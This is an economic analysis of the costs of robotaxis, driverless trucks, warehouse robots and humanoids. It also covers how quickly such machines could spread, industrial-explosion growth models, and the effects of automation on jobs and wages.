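Fares are a poor guide to these costs. A company can charge more than a human-driven service if passengers like having the car to themselves, or charge less than its costs to attract customers. A $15 fare would cover the driverless ride's hypothetical running cost twice over, but might not also cover research, depots and management.

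### Remote staff per car

Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter, which is 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 25 rides. In an average hour, the fleet made 73 of these stops and drove a total of about 15,000 miles, the distance 1,000 cars would cover at 15 miles per hour.

If each stop took a remote worker two minutes, these 73 stops would keep two or three people busy. At $40 an hour, their time would cost less than a cent per mile. But a company has to employ enough staff for its worst hours, and the San Francisco blackout showed what happens when it doesn't. The cost depends heavily on how much spare capacity it keeps:

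| Moving cars per remote worker | Cost per mile | Cost per passenger mile |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | $0.007 | $0.013 |
| 50 | $0.05 | $0.10 |
| 20 | $0.13 | $0.26 |
| 1 | $2.67 | $5.12 |

As with delivery drones, one remote worker per vehicle would save no labour. Counting stops also understates the work if it misses requests that cars make while moving, and it excludes the people who clean, charge and rescue cars.

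Waymo drove 18% more miles in the later quarter, but its cars needed remote assistance at the same rate. Since the need for help depends on miles rather than rides, driving without passengers also adds to the staff's work.

### Aurora's driverless trucks

A heavy-truck driver on the highway costs less per mile than a taxi driver, because the truck covers many more miles in an hour. Aurora, an American company that develops the software and sensors for driverless trucks, had completed nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to its *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). It had passed 500,000 by early October, according to *Driverless trucks move beyond trials* (Nordqvist, 2026).

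"Driverless" here means that nobody on board drives, though the truck may still carry people. Nordqvist notes that roadside-assistance staff sometimes ride in a rear seat, and Aurora promised in its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that a new fleet would run without the observer that a partner had requested. A truck with an observer may demonstrate good driving, but it saves little or no labour.

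Aurora can carry the freight itself for a little over $2 a mile, or the customer can own the truck and pay a subscription for the automated driver. Aurora's target for the subscription is "$0.85 plus" a mile. In 2025 the range was 65 to 85 cents, according to *Aurora Innovation at Canaccord Genuity Conference*.

Aurora's *2Q25 Shareholder Letter* cites the American Transportation Research Institute for the cost of a human driver, about $1 a mile. At that rate, the subscription would save 15 cents a mile. Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) 47th Annual Raymond James Institutional Investor Conference summary* adds a claimed 15 cents of indirect savings.

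The first saving depends on how far the driver travels in a year. American drivers of heavy trucks earned an average of $59,710 a year as of May 2025. If benefits and other costs add 40%, a driver costs about $83,600 a year, which is $1 a mile over 83,600 miles but 76 cents a mile over 110,000. At 76 cents, the driver would be nine cents a mile cheaper than Aurora's subscription. Long-haul drivers may earn more than the average, so the $1 figure could still be right, but cheaper labour alone is a weak argument for buying the system.

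A better argument is that a driverless truck doesn't have to stop for rest. US rules generally let a truck driver drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour period, after ten hours off duty. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* describes a route of about 600 miles from Fort Worth, which a person averaging 60 miles per hour could finish in one shift. The full trip from Fort Worth to Phoenix is about 1,000 miles and would take a lone driver about 27 hours, including the required rest. At the same speed, a driverless truck could arrive in about 17 hours, plus any time for fuel and inspections.

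Extra miles spread the truck's fixed costs more thinly. In an example from Nordqvist, $50,000 of annual fixed costs comes to 50 cents a mile over 100,000 miles and 25 cents over 200,000. This 25-cent saving exceeds the 15-cent saving that Aurora offers on the driver. The fixed-cost saving applies only to costs that depend on time, such as interest and parking. Fuel and tyres cost more the further a truck goes, and if the truck wears out after a certain number of miles, driving it more each year means replacing it sooner. The extra miles must also be paid ones, since hauling an empty trailer home earns nothing.

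Customers can already get some of this benefit without new technology by paying for two drivers in a truck, so that one can rest while the other drives.

### What Aurora's filings show

The trucks Aurora runs for the haulage company Werner each average more than 4,000 miles a week, or over 225,000 miles a year by Aurora's calculation. At 60 miles per hour, that is about ten hours of driving every day. A driver obeying the legal limits on hours could match that on some days but could not keep it up all year.

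Aurora's whole fleet passed 370,000 driverless miles in April and had driven nearly 440,000 by the end of June. One or two trucks could cover the difference of about 70,000 miles in that time at the Werner pace. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* explains that the company reached ten driverless trucks in December 2025 but then cut the number to prepare for its new hardware. High mileage by a few trucks shows what is possible, but not that a large fleet would find enough freight to stay as busy.

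Aurora aims to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. About 25 were operating in late July, which left about five months to add the other 175. The company expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, or about $400,000 each. At a little over $2 a mile, each truck would need almost 200,000 paid miles a year to earn that.

The new trucks carry second-generation hardware, which Aurora designed to last a million miles and expects to cost at least 50% less than the first generation. They entered service in July (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). If a kit cost $100,000 (an invented price), it would add ten cents a mile over a million miles. If it failed after 400,000 miles, it would add 25 cents a mile, enough to cancel the 15-cent saving on the driver. No truck can have driven a million miles on this hardware yet,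 because that takes more than four years even at the Werner pace.

So far the service costs much more than it earns. In the second quarter Aurora had revenue of $2 million and spent $7 million providing the service, up from $1 million and $6 million in the first. These figures include trips with a human supervisor at the wheel, so they overstate what a mature driverless service would cost. Aurora hopes to charge 85 cents a mile, but its accounts don't yet show that it can provide a mile for that amount. When an analyst on the same call asked about the cost of remote assistance and on-site support, Chris Urmson, the chief executive, described "positive trends" but gave no figures.

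A customer may also need drivers for part of the journey. Kodiak, a competitor, plans a driverless service for IKEA that covers 219 miles of a 292-mile delivery route. If people drive the other 73 miles, IKEA's hauliers must pay them for those miles and for any waiting at the handover.

### A warehouse arm and a humanoid

For warehouse robots the purchase price matters more. Rivière and Denain estimate that Stretch, the mobile arm that unloads boxes, costs $300,000 to $500,000. Suppose it lasts five years and unloads 500 boxes an hour. Maintenance and insurance cost 10% of the price each year, energy costs 50 cents an hour, and a $30-an-hour worker looks after four robots. A person on the same wage unloads 300 boxes an hour by hand, at ten cents a box.

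| Price of the robot | Cost per box, 2,000 hours a year | Cost per box, 4,000 hours a year | Hours a year to match the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 10.6 cents | 6.1 cents | 2,140 |
| $400,000 | 13.6 cents | 7.6 cents | 2,860 |
| $500,000 | 16.6 cents | 9.1 cents | 3,570 |

A full-time shift is about 2,000 hours a year. In a warehouse that runs only one shift, the robot would cost more than the person at all three prices, even though it works two-thirds faster. With two shifts, it would cost less at all three.

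Other robots are limited more by human support. Amazon's stowing robots work at 92% of human speed, and one person feeds three of them. Each robot therefore does 92% of one worker's job but takes up a third of another worker's time, so it can save at most 59% of a wage. At a wage of $25 an hour, that leaves less than $15 an hour for the machine, its energy, its repairs and the people who clear jams.

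The highest price worth paying for Figure's humanoid can be estimated from the human labor it could replace. In the company's 200-hour livestream, three robots took turns at one sorting station, each working about eight hours a day on average, no longer than a human shift. Three robots could still replace about four full-time workers, because people have days off.

Suppose a sorter costs $25 an hour, supervision of the station costs $5 an hour and the robots last three years. If the robots made no more errors than people, a buyer could pay up to about $175,000 for each without losing money, not counting energy and maintenance. But at the 95% accuracy Figure claimed for an earlier demonstration, the station would misplace about 62 packages an hour. If someone took 20 seconds to correct each one, that would cost another $8.60 an hour and lower the maximum price to about $100,000 per robot.

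### Whether long hours make up for slow work

A robot that is $k$ times slower than a person and works 20 hours a day does as much as one worker on an eight-hour shift if

$$k \leq \frac{20}{8} = 2.5$$

The limit is higher over a week. A robot that runs every day works 140 hours, compared with 40 for a full-time worker, so it can be up to 3.5 times slower and still do as much work. Only the fastest robots in Rivière and Denain's range are within that limit.

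A robot that matches a person's output may still cost more or less than that person. The last column shows the most a buyer could pay for each robot without losing money if a person costs $25 an hour, a robot lasts three years at 20 hours a day, and one supervisor on the same wage looks after ten robots. It excludes energy and repairs.

| Robot's slowness | Human hours of work in a 20-hour day | Most the robot can cost per hour | Highest purchase price |
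|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed as a person | 20 | $25.00 | $493,000 |
| 2.5 times slower | 8 | $10.00 | $164,000 |
| 5 times slower | 4 | $5.00 | $55,000 |
| 10 times slower | 2 | $2.50 | Nothing |

In the last row, supervision alone costs as much as the worker. A robot that is ten times slower needs ten times as many supervised hours for the same job, even if it works through the night. Each supervisor must therefore look after more than $k$ robots before the robots can save any money.

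Long hours also help only when there is enough work and the work can wait. A hotel laundry could leave towels for a slow robot to fold overnight. A household might have an hour of folding a week, so its robot would be idle most of the time. On a production line, a slow robot holds up everyone after it, even if it could also work evenings. Robotaxis face a similar limit because few people want a ride at four in the morning.

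### Which costs fall with scale

Research is the cost that falls fastest per mile as a fleet grows. Aurora spent $164 million on it in the second quarter of 2026, excluding share-based pay. A year of spending at that rate would come to about $14.60 a mile for 200 trucks driving 225,000 miles each, and about ten cents a mile for the 30,000 trucks that Aurora hopes to have by 2030. A price of 85 cents a mile is therefore plausible only with a very large fleet. Aurora is aiming for positive free cash flow in 2028, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026), which also lists widening losses in the third quarter.

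Equipment should also get cheaper as factories make more of it. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* reports that Aurora plans to start producing third-generation hardware in the second half of 2027. Remote staff can also cost less per vehicle, because a large team needs proportionally less spare capacity for ordinary busy periods, though not for a blackout.

The cost per mile of energy, tyres and cleaning falls little as a fleet grows, because every extra mile uses electricity or fuel and every extra passenger can leave a mess. In California, the share of miles Waymo's cars drove without a passenger rose as their total mileage increased, even though a denser fleet should find its next passengers nearby.

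Insurance could become cheaper as companies build up safety records, though the owner of a safer machine receives only part of the benefit. Waymo has about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than the human benchmark. If each crash cost society $100,000, avoiding them would be worth 31 cents a mile, about a third of the driverless taxi's hypothetical running cost. The company saves only what it or its insurer would have paid. Most of the remaining benefit goes to the people who avoid injury and to those who would have borne the other costs, so a robotaxi can save the public money even if it loses money for its owner.

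## How quickly machines could spread through physical work

Machines that are better and cheaper than people change little until there are a great many of them. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 0.006% of the miles driven in the United States. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 10% in late 2036. Growth could be much faster if robots could do nearly all the work of making more robots, including the mining and construction, but they are a long way from that.

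### The present share

The table shows how many driverless miles Waymo has added each quarter, based on its running totals. These were 127 million miles in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), 170.7 million in Chowdhry's *Waymo* (2026), and 220.6 million and 271.3 million in successive editions of Waymo's safety page.

| Quarter | Driverless miles added | Change from the previous quarter |
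|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 44 million | |
| January to March 2026 | 49.9 million | +14% |
| April to June 2026 | 50.7 million | +2% |

Waymo's weekly mileage had almost stopped growing by the spring. The company reported in March that it was driving over 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), and it gave the same figure in June (Waymo, 2026).

Growth in Waymo's mileage picked up again over the summer, at least in California, where mileage rose 18% in the third quarter, according to Hubbard's figures. Most of that increase came from cars driving without passengers. If mileage in other states stayed level, Waymo's national total rose by about 11%, to 56 million miles. California mileage nearly doubled from a year earlier, while rides in September were up 50%, a rate at which rides double about every 20 months.

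Alphabet's chief executive said in late October that Waymo had passed 300 million autonomous miles, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). We can infer little about recent growth from this total, because Waymo would have passed 300 million miles by then even at half its spring pace.

Waymo is probably behind its own schedule. Its *2025 year in review* (2025) described the company as on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In September 2026, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California, which accounted for 60% of its mileage in the spring. If California's share of rides was similar, Waymo gave about 590,000 rides a week nationally and would need 70% more within three months to reach a million.

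Americans drove 1,643.6 billion miles in the first half of 2026, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Volume Trends* (2026). Waymo's 100.6 million miles were about one in every 16,000. Including Tesla's robotaxis would barely change that share, because they have driven only about 10 million miles in total, some of which may have been supervised.

China has driverless fleets of a similar size. Baidu reported that by the end of October 2025 its cars had driven more than 140 million kilometres (87 million miles) with nobody at the wheel and were giving up to 250,000 driverless rides a week. Another Chinese company, Pony.ai, had more than 1,100 robotaxis at the end of 2025. Even if both fleets have tripled in the year since, they still do a tiny share of China's driving.

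Factory robots are far more numerous but spreading more slowly. According to the International Federation of Robotics (2026), the number in use rose 9% in 2025 to 5 million, and factories installed more than 600,000 new ones, 11% more than in 2024. At 9% a year, the number in use doubles about every eight years. The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers, or about 700 for every industrial robot.

### How many doublings remain

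If a share $s_0$ doubles every $D$ years, the time it needs to reach a share $s$ is

$$t = D \log_2 \frac{s}{s_0}$$

Waymo's share in the first half of 2026 gives these dates:

| Waymo's share of US miles | Doublings needed | If it doubles every year | If it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.7 | 2036 | 2047 |
| 100% | 14.0 | 2040 | 2054 |

Growing from 10% to 100% takes only 3.3 doublings, so exponential growth can seem unimportant for a decade and then change an industry within a few years. But no technology keeps doubling until it reaches 100%, since the remaining customers are usually harder to win. A common alternative is to assume that the odds $s/(1-s)$, where $s$ is the share, double at regular intervals. Early growth looks the same, but growth slows as the share rises. On this assumption, Waymo would reach 90% in 2043 if the odds doubled every year, and in 2060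 if they doubled every two years.

Adding a second company as large as Waymo would bring these dates forward by only one doubling time. Empty miles would delay them. If robotaxis drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, they would have to cover almost twice the distance to replace the same trips in private cars, which would take about one more doubling.

The type of road matters more for the final share of driving. About 32% of American driving in June 2026 was on rural roads, so a service confined to cities could cover at most 68% of it.

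### What could slow the doublings

**Factories and capital.** Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars in June (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). If those cars did all of Waymo's driving that spring, each was covering about 52,000 miles a year. At that rate, driving a tenth of all US miles would take about 6.4 million cars. Americans buy around 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, so the car industry could build 6.4 million in about five months if it made nothing else. But Waymo's own plant in Arizona, which fits sensors and computers to finished cars, was designed for tens of thousands a year. At 50,000 a year, it would need more than a century to equip all 6.4 million.

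Rivers reports that the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November, about 16% more than in June. At that rate, it would take almost two years to double, or longer if the June recall left out some cars that could not use freeways.

At the $120,000 per car assumed in the earlier comparison with human-driven taxis, 6.4 million cars would cost about $770 billion. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Investors would probably supply much more if each car earned a good profit. But the Alphabet division that includes Waymo had an operating loss of $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter. The division also contains other businesses, so Waymo's own loss is unknown.

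Humanoid makers start from a lower base. Unitree, one of the largest, shipped just over 5,000 robots in 2025, and Figure and 1X have each opened factories that can make about 10,000 a year. The Bank of America forecast of 1.2 million shipments in 2030 implies that annual shipments will double about every 13 months from 2026.

**Parts and minerals.** A humanoid needs dozens of compact, powerful motors, and the best ones use magnets made with rare-earth metals. China produces most of these magnets. When it tightened export controls in April 2025, Elon Musk said the resulting magnet shortage was affecting Tesla's Optimus robot. If each humanoid needed 3 kilograms of magnets, 1.2 million of them would need 3,600 tonnes, a small part of the roughly 250,000 tonnes the world makes each year. Making a hundred million humanoids a year would take more than current output. Minerals are unlikely to prevent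 the next few doublings, although a trade dispute could delay them. Later doublings would require new mines and refineries, or motors that use other materials.

Regulators can suddenly expand or restrict where driverless cars may operate. After California approved Waymo's expansion in August 2026, the area covered by Waymo's reports to the state grew from five counties to 18. Hubbard points out that Waymo may operate throughout this area but doesn't necessarily give rides in all of it. In November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. It did so although Waymo had reported no collisions or injuries from a fault involving closed lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

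Liability also gives driverless-car companies good reason to expand more slowly than they could build cars. If a software fault caused similar crashes across a fleet, one company would face all the claims and might lose its permits.

**Redesigning workplaces.** Fitting a robot arm into a production line often costs several times as much as the arm, because engineers have to arrange the parts, guards and software around it. More capable AI could reduce that cost by adapting to the line as it is. But some redesign would still be worthwhile. For instance, Amazon's stowing robots need a person to unpack items and feed them in, and a warehouse planned around robots might not need anyone to do that.

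**Replacing old equipment.** Roughly 600,000 factory robots were installed in 2025, but the number in use rose by only about 410,000, so roughly 190,000 of the new ones must have replaced robots that were retired. The US has about 290 million cars and trucks. Even if every new one sold from tomorrow were driverless, replacing them all would take about 18 years at the current rate of sales. Robotaxis partly avoid this delay because each covers as much distance as four or five average vehicles, and customers can start using them without selling their own cars.

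### How fast electric motors and tractors spread

Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, more than half by 1919 and around 80% by 1929. The economic historian Paul David explained why the change took decades in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Steam-powered factories had one large engine that turned every machine through shafts and belts. At first, owners only replaced the engine with an electric motor, which saved little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work, often in a new single-storey building. Many owners waited to do this until their old factory had worn out.

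Tractors also took decades to spread. American farms had about 246,000 in 1920, 920,000 in 1930, 1.6 million in 1940 and 3.4 million in 1950. The number doubled about every five years in the 1920s, then took more than ten years to double. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) attributes the slow adoption to poor early tractors and low wages in the 1930s, which made it cheap to keep using horses and the people who handled them, rather than to slow or stubborn farmers. Adoption sped up as tractors improved and wages rose.

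If robots follow the pattern of tractors, they will spread quickly once they are cheap and good enough, and the recent pace of improvement is encouraging. If they are more like electric motors, a long reorganisation will follow even after that point. Electric motors took 30 years to go from 5% to 80%, and Waymo's share would still have to double almost ten times to reach 5%.

AI does have one advantage over both, because a software update can improve every robot already at work, whereas a farmer had to buy a new tractor to get a better one. But an update helps only if the robots' hardware is good enough to benefit from it.

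### Robots that build robots

The argument for an industrial explosion is that this history stops being a guide once machines can do all the work of making more machines. In an ordinary economy, a company that doubles its machinery without hiring anyone soon has idle machines. If robots can operate the machines, build the factories and mine the ore, then twice as many robots and factories can produce about twice as much, including twice as many new robots and factories. The economy then grows at a rate of roughly

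$$g = \frac{i}{v} - \delta, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 2}{g}$$

where $i$ is the share of output that goes into new equipment, $v$ is the number of years of output it would take to build all the existing equipment, $\delta$ is the fraction of equipment that wears out each year, and $T$ is the doubling time. The figures below are illustrative.

| Situation | $i$ | $v$ | $\delta$ | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
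| Roughly a rich economy today | 20% | 3 years | 5% | 42 years |
| Robots do all the work, half of output reinvested | 50% | 3 years | 5% | 6 years |
| The same, with 80% reinvested | 80% | 3 years | 5% | 3 years |
| Equipment that is much quicker to build | 80% | 1 year | 10% | 1 year |

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimated that fully automated industry could reproduce itself about once a year with current physical technology, and faster as the technology improved. In the table, that pace requires equipment to pay for itself in about a year and owners to reinvest most of what it makes. With equipment like today's, industry would take several years to double, which would still be extraordinarily fast.

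A single robot might pay back its price very quickly. In the earlier comparison, a robot that was 2.5 times slower than a person did work worth $10 an hour. Working 20 hours a day, it would do $73,000 of work in a year, and 1X sells its household humanoid for $20,000. But that price depends on existing mines, chip factories and power stations. If the number of robots doubled without more of these, parts would soon become more expensive, so the whole supply chain has to grow at a similar rate.

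Whether robots could run that supply chain depends on the tasks in it. People who defend the argument have used US job data to sort the work that a self-reproducing industrial economy would need:

| Type of work | Share of the labour |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible for a remote worker | More than half |
| Operating vehicles, cranes and similar machines | 6% |
| Reading instruments and inspecting things | 8% |
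| Moving about and using the hands | 33% |

About half of the manual work is in factories, where engineers can design the surroundings to suit machines. Another third is outdoors, and the rest is maintenance and repair. Repair is the hardest to automate, because breakdowns vary and often happen in cramped places where a worker has to feel for a connector they can't see. Designers of new plants could avoid some of this difficulty by using modules that a machine can pull out and replace.

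The breakdown makes full automation look more feasible, since the economy could do without robot waiters or hairdressers. But it assumes an AI that can do any remote job, and the judgement that existing robot bodies could do most of the manual work rests partly on demonstrations in which people controlled the robots. A teleoperated robot loading a dishwasher shows that its body can do the task, but not how often it would break down after a year on a building site.

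Even a small remainder of human work would limit growth. If people still had to do a fraction $h$ of the original labour for each unit of output, the same workforce could support an economy only $1/h$ times as large. The economy could grow tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, if a tenth of the work remained, and could double about five times if 3% remained. Workers from other industries could add another doubling or two, particularly if AI guided them through unfamiliar tasks. After that, growth would depend on automating the remaining work, and anyone who could do that work would be in great demand.

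### Whether people and organisations set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But companies still have to reorganise work, regulators have to decide what to allow, and people have to learn what they can trust.

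The distribution of factory robots partly supports this view. Companies everywhere can buy similar robots, yet Asia accounted for 74% of new ones in 2024, compared with 16% for Europe and 9% for the Americas (Francis, *Global robot demand in factories ‘doubles over 10 years’*, 2025). China alone has around 2 million in use, about 40% of the world's total (International Federation of Robotics, *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*, 2026). American factories installed 38,000 in 2025, more than a third of them in the car industry (International Federation of Robotics, *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth*, 2026). Part of the gap between regions reflects how much each one manufactures. Government policy and companies' willingness to rebuild their production lines probably explain some of the rest.

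Driverless cars are a more ambiguous case. Some of the delay was organisational, since California took almost nine months to approve the passenger safety plan for territory its DMV had already accepted. But regulators banned the cars from freeways because the software kept driving them into work zones, and better software would have avoided the ban. When the machines also have serious faults, a slow rollout is weak evidence that institutions are the main obstacle.

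Defenders of the industrial explosion can answer that it wouldn't require millions of reluctant companies to change. A few owners could build new plants designed for machines and sell much of the output to one another, which would avoid many of the delays that slowed the adoption of electric motors. The owners would still need land, mineral rights, connections to the power grid and permission to build, and neighbours and governments would have plenty of time to object if the first few doublings took years. A government that saw military or economic advantage in growth might remove these obstacles quickly, so the pace could differ greatly between countries.

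On present evidence, Kapoor and colleagues are more likely to be right about the next several years, because existing organisations will have to adopt machines that still need a lot of human help. The evidence is much less informative about robots that could do nearly all industrial work, because none have existed.

### Jobs and pay where machines already work

The best evidence on robots and jobs concerns scripted factory robots. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) separated the effect of robots from national trends by comparing US local labour markets that had more of the industries adopting robots with those that had less, between 1990 and 2007. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%.

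Germany had many more robots, but *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that they did not reduce total employment there. They reduced manufacturing jobs, but additional service jobs made up the difference. Many workers stayed with their employer and moved to new tasks, while fewer young people entered manufacturing. A robot's effect on jobs therefore depends on how employers and labour markets respond, as well as on what the robot can do.

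Amazon illustrates how robots and jobs can grow together. It had fewer than 100,000 employees when it bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012. By the end of 2024 it had more than 1.5 million employees, and it has since passed a million robots. Robots helped make deliveries cheap and fast, which attracted more orders, and people did the tasks that robots couldn't.

In October 2025 The New York Times reported on internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team expected automation to let the company sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to its US workforce, which would otherwise have to grow by more than 600,000 people. At a warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, built around robots, Amazon employed about a quarter fewer people than it would have without the automation. Robot technicians there earned at least $24.45 an hour, while pay for most other workers started at $19.50. Only about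 160 of the more than 2,000 workers were technicians, so few of the people no longer needed could move into these better-paid jobs. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring plans.

Driverless vehicles are still too few to have a visible effect on national employment. Waymo's passengers travelled about 17 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. If human taxis carry a passenger for 60% of their miles and average 15 miles per hour, those trips would take about 3,900 full-time drivers. California has more than 800,000 ride-hailing drivers, though most work part-time. If Aurora's planned 200 trucks match the best pace its trucks have reached so far, they could replace between 400 and 550 of the country's roughly two million truck drivers.

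The effect could be much larger in a single city. The data company YipitData estimated that by spring 2025 Waymo had about a quarter of ride-hailing bookings in the part of San Francisco it served. Some of those rides may not have replaced rides with human drivers, since the service attracts tourists and people who prefer to travel alone. To measure the effect on drivers, researchers would need to compare what drivers earned per hour, counting unpaid waiting time as hours worked, before and after Waymo expanded. They would also need the same figures from similar cities without driverless taxis.

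### Whether comparative advantage would protect wages

If machines eventually became better than people at every physical task, people would still have a comparative advantage in some of them. That would give them something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee good pay. An employer will not pay a person more than it costs to have a machine produce the same amount, so the hourly wage has a ceiling:

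$$w \leq \frac{a_p}{a_m}\, r$$

Here $a_p$ and $a_m$ are the hourly output of the person and the machine, and $r$ is the machine's hourly cost. In the earlier warehouse example, the worker folded 40 shirts an hour and the robot folded 60 at a cost of $30 an hour, so the ceiling was $20.

The most the worker can earn then depends on $r$. Suppose a $20,000 robot lasts three years at 20 hours a day. The purchase price comes to 91 cents an hour. If energy, repairs and computing bring the total to $2, the worker can earn no more than $1.33 an hour. The US federal minimum wage is $7.25, so in practice nobody could legally hire the worker for that job.

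Machine time stays expensive only if machines remain scarce compared with the work people want from them. A shortage of computing power could keep them scarce. If the chips that control a robot could earn $50 an hour in drug research, using them to fold shirts would mean giving up that money. The ceiling on the human folder's wage would then be at least $33 an hour. But high returns would encourage companies to build more chips until the price fell. Wages would stay high only if demand for machines kept growing faster than supply, or if something that machines need and people don't remained limited.

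An industrial explosion would tend to remove that protection. If the stock of machines doubled every year or two, the price of using them would move towards the cost of making and running them. People might earn very good wages at first, while the last few tasks still needed human hands, but those wages might then fall as robots learned to do these tasks too.

Lower prices would partly offset the fall in wages. Suppose a household spends half its money on goods and half on housing. If wages and the prices of goods both fell by 80% while housing costs stayed the same, the household's old purchases would cost 60% as much as before, and its wage would buy only a third of what it used to. It would buy even less if demand from machines raised the price of land and energy.

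The economist Daniel Susskind has shown with formal models that wages can fall towards zero as people are confined to a shrinking set of tasks. Other models have a better outcome for workers, but only if the economy keeps creating new tasks in which people have the comparative advantage. Comparative advantage alone can't determine which outcome will happen.

### Work that people want other people to do

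Susskind also describes two limits on automation that would apply even if machines were plentiful. The first is that people may prefer things done by humans. They may value a hand-carved table partly because a person made it, or enjoy watching someone perform at the height of human ability. Chess is more popular than ever, although computers have outplayed the world champion since 1997. By the same reasoning, a robot that runs a half-marathon faster than any human is no threat to professional runners. People who are ill or dying may also want care from someone who can feel for them, however well a robot could lift and wash them.

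The other limit is moral. Many people believe a human should make certain decisions, such as whether to fire a weapon, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Some think only a person can be held responsible for such decisions, and others think people owe it to one another not to hand them to a machine.

Both limits could weaken. Tastes change, and few people would insist on a human surgeon if a robot's patients were ten times less likely to die. People with moral objections would face the same pressure, unless they think human involvement matters regardless of the results.

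Neither limit applies to much of today's physical work. Hardly anyone cares whether a person unloads a container or drives a lorry at night, and some taxi passengers prefer having no driver. Care work, the largest exception, already employs millions of people. It could employ many more if machines made everything else cheap, but patients, their families or governments would need enough income to pay for it.
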